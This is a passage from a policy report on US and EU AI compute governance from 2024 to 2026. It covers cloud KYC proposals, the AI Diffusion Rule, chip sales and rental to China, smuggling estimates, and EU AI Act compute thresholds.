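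BIS estimated that the cloud proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate assumes the rule would affect 25 companies, and the high estimate assumes 1,837, the number of telecommunications resellers in the country. BIS estimated that checking each new account would take 20 minutes and cost about $39, and that each company would have between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year. Those account numbers seem low for the four providers that dominate the market. A provider with a million new foreign accounts would spend $39 million on checks alone.

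BIS did not estimate the benefits in dollars, saying it lacked the data. It argued that cyberattacks are expensive and becoming more common, which is true but does not show how many attacks identity checks would prevent. Some of the 2021 commenters expected the checks to prevent very few, because skilled attackers know how to get past them.

Commenters also warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign clouds, particularly if they feared that the US government might cut them off. ITIF, too, thought the proposal would make American providers less competitive. BIS responded by requiring the Secretary to weigh competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but this didn't address the risk that customers would leave because they disliked the identity checks.

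This objection is strongest against the rule's original purpose of catching hackers, because someone who wants one server can find a foreign provider in minutes. A company that wanted 32,000 H100s had far fewer options, though a provider in Japan could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The only good reply in such cases was Egan and Heim's earlier point that other countries would need similar rules.

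**Legal authority.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to demand information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, a term that also covers homeland security. BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who could build such models and whether they were reliable and secure enough for military use.

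That part of the argument fits the law fairly well. BIS also argued that the government needed test results on dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or could copy itself, so that industry could prepare for enemies with similar models. Collecting these results looks more like safety regulation than a study of military supply, and the reports had no end date. In BIS's favor, it proposed only to collect information, not to stop anyone from training or releasing a model. The government abandoned the plan before any court ruled on it.

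### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the instruction to collect reports from developers, along with the order's thresholds. BIS had not yet finalized its proposal to require quarterly reports. The Defense Production Act, which BIS also uses to survey other industries, did not change, so BIS could presumably survey AI developers again, but it was no longer under an order to do so.

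It is hard to judge how useful the reports were because the Defense Production Act generally requires BIS to keep survey answers confidential. The public never learned what the companies disclosed in 2024 or whether officials acted on it.

When Biden's Executive Order 14110 was revoked, the cloud proposal lost only part of its legal basis. The reports on foreign AI training and most of the duties concerning foreign resellers came from that order. The identity checks and special measures came from Trump's own Executive Order 13984 of 2021, which he did not revoke. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), Trump extended the underlying emergency for another year from April 2026. The notice marks Executive Order 14110 as revoked and lists Executive Order 13984 without that mark.

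Comments on the cloud proposal closed on April 29, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not enacted, based on a copy of the proposal from March 2025. There is no sign that Commerce has since finished or formally withdrawn the rule, so the proposal appears dormant and binds no one. Commerce could still finish the identity-check requirements under the 2021 order, but it would probably need a new order or a different law to require reports on foreign AI training.

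## January to May 2025: a worldwide license system for AI chips

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that exporters would need a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS set out the requirement in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered the data-center chips that already needed a license for China and added the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

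BIS had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips out of China and other embargoed countries, and now wanted to control large numbers of chips everywhere else. BIS argued that chips in any foreign country were at some risk of theft or diversion, and pointed again to purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It also wanted companies to build the clusters that train the most advanced models mainly in the United States and in countries it trusted.

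### Three groups of countries

BIS divided the world into three groups:

- The United States and 18 allies: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries (Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland). Companies based in these countries could receive unlimited chips there under a license exception.
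- Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, along with Macau. BIS would continue to presume denial.
- All other countries, where BIS set limits on quantity.

Fortune (2025) noted that the middle group included close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies. BIS said it had chosen allies whose governments took measures against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance shared security interests, but it did not publish an assessment of individual countries with the rule.

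The exception for allies depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use it. Buyers that could use it had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the allied group for training the largest closed models, those trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

That promise would have closed part of the rental gap left in 2023. A Japanese cloud provider could still have bought as many H100s as it liked, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train such a model on them for a Chinese customer. The customer could still have rented the chips for smaller training runs or inference.

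### Limits for the middle group

For each country in the middle group, BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP on the chips it would license from 2025 through 2027. In H100s, that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, and then refuse any more. The cap was the same for India as for Iceland, but BIS could double it for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

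A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license if it bought them directly rather than through a distributor. The limit applied to a whole corporate group, so a parent company couldn't get more by ordering through several subsidiaries. Chips bought this way didn't count toward the country's cap, which covered only chips licensed by BIS.

Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and now split it in two:

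- A national validated end user could come from any country outside the embargoed group. It needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its limit in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.064 billion in 2027 (about 320,000).
- A universal validated end user had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies, and a single approval let it build anywhere outside the embargoed group. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

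BIS set the national limits to keep each company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips bought under either status didn't count toward a country's cap. A country could therefore host far more than 50,000 H100s if most of them belonged to companies that had accepted BIS's conditions.

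A validated company had to meet FedRAMP High, the American security standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify its compliance every year. It had to vet its staff, stop depending on Chinese companies for AI chips and advanced networking equipment, and report twice a year on where its chips were. BIS could inspect its records and facilities. National applicants also had to give BIS a list of their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. For validated companies, BIS would have combined control over chip sales with limits on rental, regular reports and inspections.

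### A data center in Poland

Suppose a company wants to install 30,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 475 million, in Poland. The table shows how the company would fare under each route.

| Route | Who could use it | Result for 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | Companies from outside the embargoed group | About 1,700 chips a year, so the full order would take more than 17 years |
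| Ordinary license | Companies from outside the embargoed group | Approval likely if Poland had room; the order would use 60% of its cap |
| National validated end user | A Polish company, for example | Within the limit from the first quarter of 2025 |
| Universal validated end user | A company from the United States or an ally | Within the limit if the company owned the equivalent of about 429,000 H100s worldwide |

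If the company used an ordinary license, BIS could license only about 19,900 more H100s for Poland until the end of 2027. It would have to refuse a second project of the same size unless the Polish government gave the assurances needed to raise the cap.

The universal route let larger companies put more chips in a country such as Poland. A cloud provider with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them there, while one with 100,000 could put only 7,000. In *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the law firm Wiley Rein expected the largest American cloud companies to be the main initial recipients of universal status.

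At 16 bits and 40% utilization, 30,000 H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days. The chip limits alone would therefore not have prevented a Polish data center from training a model with that much compute. A validated company would have needed BIS's permission to train a closed model of that size there. BIS set no such general requirement for owners with ordinary licenses, although it could attach conditions to a license.

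### Model weights and a warning to cloud companies

BIS also required a license to export the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. It considered weights even riskier to export than chips, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS would deny licenses by default for companies from outside the United States and the 18 allies.

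Companies from those countries could store their weights anywhere outside the embargoed group if the facility met the security requirements. An American developer could therefore run its model in its own Polish data center. Polish customers could also use the model over the internet, since BIS placed no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces.

A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. BIS exempted published weights, saying their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. A developer in any country, including China, could therefore have loosened the control on American models by publishing a model more capable than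 any already published. The US government returned to controlling finished models in June 2026, when it used export law against a model developer.

BIS still didn't treat renting out chips as an export, but it warned cloud providers about the weights that a customer's training run would produce. If a provider helped train a covered model for a company from outside the United States and the 18 allies, it was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to get one. If the weights left without a license, BIS might hold the provider responsible for helping to break the law. In 2009 BIS had told providers that they didn't need to ask a customer's nationality, but under the new guidance they would have needed to know where their largest customers' parent companies were based.

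### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that a worldwide license requirement would show officials where advanced chips were and who was using them. It also said that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would give the government time to study each generation of models and develop protections, and that the caps would encourage companies to accept security conditions in return for more chips. The White House also argued on commercial grounds that the world's AI should run on "American rails", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*.

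The evidence of diversion supports licensing and reporting better than it supports caps. Nineteen front companies could have used the low-volume exception to buy about 32,000 H100s in a year, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, without any of the chips counting toward a country's cap. The paperwork offered the best chance of catching them, because sellers had to send BIS each buyer's certificate and give notice of any shipment of more than about 200 H100s. The caps make more sense as a way to keep the largest clusters in trusted countries, which is a much broader aim than keeping chips from China.

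NVIDIA, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. It argued in a statement that Washington had been wise not to dictate the design and sale of mainstream computers. Two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association for chip companies and SEMI for toolmakers, also complained in a letter to Biden (Virtualization Review, 2025).

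NVIDIA's complaint about secrecy had some basis. The export control law let BIS skip the usual advance notice and comment, and comments were due the day companies had to start complying. However, Trade Compliance Resource Hub noted news reports that Biden's officials had consulted Trump's incoming team.

Objections also came from the companies that buy chips and the countries that BIS had capped. *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025) described displeasure among both, and Wiley Rein reported considerable pushback from US allies. Even cloud companies that won universal status faced limits on where they could put their own chips. To a NATO member such as Poland, the cap meant that Washington trusted it less than it trusted Germany. Caps on friendly countries would also have given many more buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

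### Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

The Commerce Department adopted several of these objections in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS had expected only about 800 additional submissions from exporters, but that figure did not reflect the cost of meeting the security requirements.

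Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and the department promised a replacement. Exporters had already been able to use the new license exceptions since January, and BIS had started counting licensed chips toward the country caps. But BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no evidence of whether they would have reduced diversion or driven customers away.

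The announcement also left the rule in the federal code, where the exception for allies still appeared in August 2026, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The formal rescission is discussed again with the November 2026 rule.

At first, BIS replaced the rule with three guidance documents, all issued on May 13. One warned companies about the legal risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, and another described ways to stop diversion in supply chains. The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dealt with training AI models for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. It said that a license might be necessary for:

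- selling advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training
- transferring chips already in a provider's possession for that purpose
- providing support or services for the training, if the supplier is an American.

In each case, the supplier needed a license only if it knew the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS was applying its long-standing exception for weapons work to AI training. But it also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such work, even if they had broken no rule.

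The guidance was not a regulation, but it mattered legally because it gave exporters "knowledge" of the risks that could trigger a license requirement, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explained. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described the result as more checking for companies and more freedom for countries that the old rule would have limited.

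In practice, the country rules of October 2023 again governed chip sales. A Polish company could buy 30,000 H100s without a license, while a Saudi company still needed to apply for one. The rules for renting chips had changed less. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted the largest training runs for Chinese customers, whatever their purpose. The new guidance covered runs of any size, but only if they were for weapons or military intelligence. A cloud provider in Malaysia could still rent H100s to a Chinese retailer to train an ordinary commercial model.

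## May 2025 to October 2026: conditional chip sales and rental through third countries

After dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the Trump administration negotiated chip sales country by country and chip by chip. It eventually agreed to let China buy chips whose TPP was more than three times the 2023 limit, on conditions that covered who could use them after delivery. Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented even better chips in Southeast Asia.

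### The H20 and the Gulf deals

NVIDIA designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, and its TPP of about 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which exporters had to notify BIS. But it has fast memory, which the 2023 limits didn't count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count all the AI chips that Chinese companies own or can use, calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference. It estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s.

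The Commerce Department began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In August, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales in China of the H20 and AMD's comparable chip. By then the main obstacle to sales was the Chinese government. China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, and state media later called the chip unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

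The Gulf deals involved far better chips. Fudzilla (2025) reported that during Trump's Middle East visit in May 2025, NVIDIA signed agreements to send hundreds of thousands of AI chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The sales still needed licenses, so American officials could bargain over each buyer's ties to China. They had done so in 2024, when they made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese companies to keep its access to NVIDIA's chips, according to The Decoder.

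In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided that both met security and reporting requirements. By TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 119,000 H100s, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let BIS approve for a whole country under ordinary licenses through 2027.

### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

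In December 2025, Trump said that NVIDIA could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 (15,832) but faster memory. BIS set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Exporters still needed a license, but BIS would judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

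A chip qualified if its TPP was below 21,000 and it exchanged less than 6,500 GB/s with its memory. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just fits. NVIDIA's B200, at about 36,000, does not. The exporter also had to certify, among other things, that:

- the chips sold to China would have no more than half the total TPP of those it had shipped to American customers since the product's launch
- the sale would not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American users
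- an independent laboratory in the United States would test samples from every shipment
- no military or weapons user would receive the chips or remote access to them.

If NVIDIA had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the cap would have let it export up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, could not qualify because it had no American shipments. The cap therefore removed the incentive to design chips specially for the Chinese market.

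The supply condition is harder to apply. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company would fall short of demand for its newest chips. If advanced factory lines are all busy, an H200 made for China arguably displaces something an American customer is waiting for. BIS did not specify how officials should decide.

The laboratory had to be American and have no financial interest in the deal. It would confirm that the chips were no faster than the license application stated, but BIS relied on the buyer for information about who would use them. The exporter had to obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and physical security. If the buyer rented out computing, the exporter also had to list any intended remote users located in, or belonging to companies based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea,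 Cuba or Venezuela.

For a Chinese cloud company, such a list would include nearly every customer for those chips, and it would go to the US government. The buyer and its customers also had to promise not to pass the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the license did not name, unless BIS agreed. Read literally, this would stop them from publishing those weights the way Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but the rule did not provide for inspectors in Chinese data centers.

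The new policy applied only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumed denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. Alibaba, for example, might get a license to install H200s in Hangzhou but was unlikely to get one for Malaysia.

### A 25% payment and few deliveries

The chips went through the United States partly so that the government could collect a share of each sale. Trump had asked for 25%, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected the money as an import duty. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and NVIDIA had to bring them into the United States, pay the duty and have them tested before exporting them, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* linked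 the detour to reported worries among Chinese officials that someone might tamper with the chips on the way. The duty also gave the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts for security reasons.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, exporters applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to congressional records described in Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Tencent received approval for 150,000, although Reuters had reported a limit of 75,000 per customer. The Pentagon had listed Tencent as a Chinese military company in January 2025, as Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* pointed out. The January 2026 rule did not automatically exclude companies on that list because it used the export regulations' own definition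 of a military user.

Washington had approved the sales, but NVIDIA had delivered no H200s to China by mid-May, and one source told Reuters that buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). China's planning agency then began approving purchases one at a time. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, but regulators wanted most of each company's allowance to stay in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

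Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that in November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and NVIDIA stopped shipping without giving a reason. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, those H200s would draw 750 megawatts, more than the combined capacity of all Hong Kong's data centers, which is about 581 megawatts. NVIDIA had nevertheless sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. A 25% charge on those sales would be $600 million.

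### Why Southeast Asia bought so many chips

Taiwan's monthly computer exports to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion two years later, Tom's Hardware reported. Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand also began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Some of this growth was unrelated to export controls. The region offered land, electricity and governments on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Tan (2026) noted in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that American cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

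But the controls made the region especially useful to Chinese companies. BIS had left these four countries out of its 2023 license requirement, so local data centers could rent any NVIDIA chip to Chinese customers. Malaysia required no license to import AI chips and did not make data centers disclose their users. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cited industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity served the Chinese market. NVIDIA told its cloud partners there to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

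Outsiders can see data centers more easily than they can identify the customers. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* used satellite and drone images to estimate that one campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, holds the equivalent of 584,000 H100s. It lists the chips' owner as unknown.

### Rental by Chinese companies

Several large rental deals became public. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, at a hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion (Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026)). Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia, according to Tan.

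These deals provide very different amounts of computing power. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, ByteDance's 36,000 B200s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 36 days, while INF Tech's 2,300 chips would need about a year and a half.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, where they rented servers to train models they planned to take home, the Wall Street Journal reported (Fortune (2025)). Lawyers, journalists and policy analysts generally described such rental as legal. In November 2026, BIS partly disagreed, claiming that its 2023 headquarters rule had already covered some of these deals.

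Tan suggests several reasons why Washington might have left the rental route open. American intelligence agencies can learn something about Chinese developers who use American cloud providers, and a threat to cut off access is useful in negotiations only until the government carries it out. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. The intelligence argument is weaker for data centers in Malaysia than for those in Virginia, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States for that reason.

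### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers

The 2023 headquarters rule required a license to sell chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but not to rent chips to them. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the sales requirement into its worldwide license system. When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, some sellers evidently concluded that the older requirement had lapsed too.

BIS rejected that reading a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026). The agency said that only the new parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were suspended, so the older requirement still applied.

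By then, Chinese affiliates in Southeast Asia may have bought several hundred thousand restricted chips, according to industry estimates reported by Reuters and cited in *Nvidia GPU crackdown hits China-linked Southeast Asia data centers* (Pao, 2026). BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, and it did not order anyone to switch chips off. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes that the guidance did not define "bona fide operators". The guidance also did not change the rules on renting chips in locally owned data centers.

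### Diversion of hardware

Diversion means sending the chips themselves to a buyer or place that the license rules forbid. In the best-documented large case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

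China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with smuggling, but customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap alone is weak evidence of it.

Stronger evidence comes from a rack of servers in Shanghai that held 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally in late 2025 (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). Malaysia had required a permit to export such chips since July 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer, but said the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

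### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware.

In October 2025, the New York Times reported allegations that Megaspeed had made its chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. These are very different accusations, since many lawyers thought the first practice was legal. Bloomberg later reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, while NVIDIA had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage, or at sites that NVIDIA did not count. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate allows for the possibility that none reached China.

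Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows US export law. In November 2026, it hired an American law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. NVIDIA had at first denied that the company had ties to China.

US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. Commerce requested NVIDIA's sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department later took over the criminal case. BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they could divert chips. That standard concerns future risk, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* noted that nobody had established that any diversion had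 taken place. Financing documents linked the rack in Shanghai to a facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, but Gigabyte has not identified Megaspeed as the buyer.

The listing came 17 months after NVIDIA's own ban. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted the department, and that the Justice Department then took the case (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether NVIDIA holdings linked to the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced the decisions.

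The delay became a scandal in autumn 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on November 12 and returned as chief executive on November 23 after Trump lobbied the board. China calls the spying accusation groundless. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

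### How much compute China has

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), based on their peak speed at 8-bit precision. ChinaTalk estimated each source of China's supply separately. For smuggled and remotely used chips, it ran simulations that drew thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
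| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts worldwide. A companion article at ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Its author admitted to a good deal of guesswork and warned that both figures could be wrong and agree only by coincidence.

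For smuggling alone, Epoch AI's median is higher, at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI averaged two calculations. The first started with publicly alleged cases, which total almost 300,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI put at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each probably sells. This calculation and ChinaTalk's estimate both draw on a study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

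How much compute China rents is even less certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, added up reported deals to get a minimum of 670,000 H100e. King got a maximum of 9 million by taking all the chips sold and subtracting those that cloud companies could not be renting to China, such as the ones American AI developers use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the minimum, but cloud companies do not publish it.

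Chinese companies can apparently use remote chips for large training runs. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models in Southeast Asia (Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*). ChinaTalk doubted that this could work because of delays in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center.

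The controls appear to have worked best at limiting how many chips China owns. ChinaTalk estimates that China's share of world compute falls to about 9% when chips it uses remotely are excluded. Epoch AI similarly found, using customs and production data, that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, compared with 72% in the United States. Smuggled chips have also been expensive, reselling for up to twice the manufacturer's price. But nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so these shares do not measure the controls' full effect.

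They worked much less well on access. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, smuggled and remotely used chips make up about half of China's compute, and the remote chips outnumber the smuggled ones by more than two to one. If so, stopping all smuggling would still have left China with the larger of these two sources. The US government was also willing to increase China's supply. The 879,000 chips it approved by May 2026 would have increased China's compute by about 31% if Beijing had let them in, nearly as much as all the remote access in ChinaTalk's estimate.

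## 2024 to 2026: disclosure laws triggered by training compute

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order directing the Commerce Department to collect reports from American AI developers. The duty to disclose now comes from four laws, one each in the European Union and three American states. Under all four, training compute helps determine which developers must explain how they manage the risks of their models.

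### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024 and sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a label the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

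A developer can estimate the total in advance. For most language models, a good approximation is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the weights afterward takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

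6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold, but only 38% of the 10^26 that the American states use.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it, so the notice may come before training ends. In the same notice, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months.

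Developers will probably contest the presumption more often over time, because the threshold is fixed while the bar for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models. A developer that crosses 10^25 while its rivals train with a hundred times as much compute can reasonably argue that its model doesn't match theirs.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must also secure the models and report serious incidents. Most of the information goes only to the Commission's AI Office. The public mainly gets a summary of the training data, which every developer of a general-purpose model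 must publish whether or not the model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

The EU AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

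### The Commission's first inquiries

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which it still prefers to formal measures. Since August 2026, it has also been able to demand information and access to models, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

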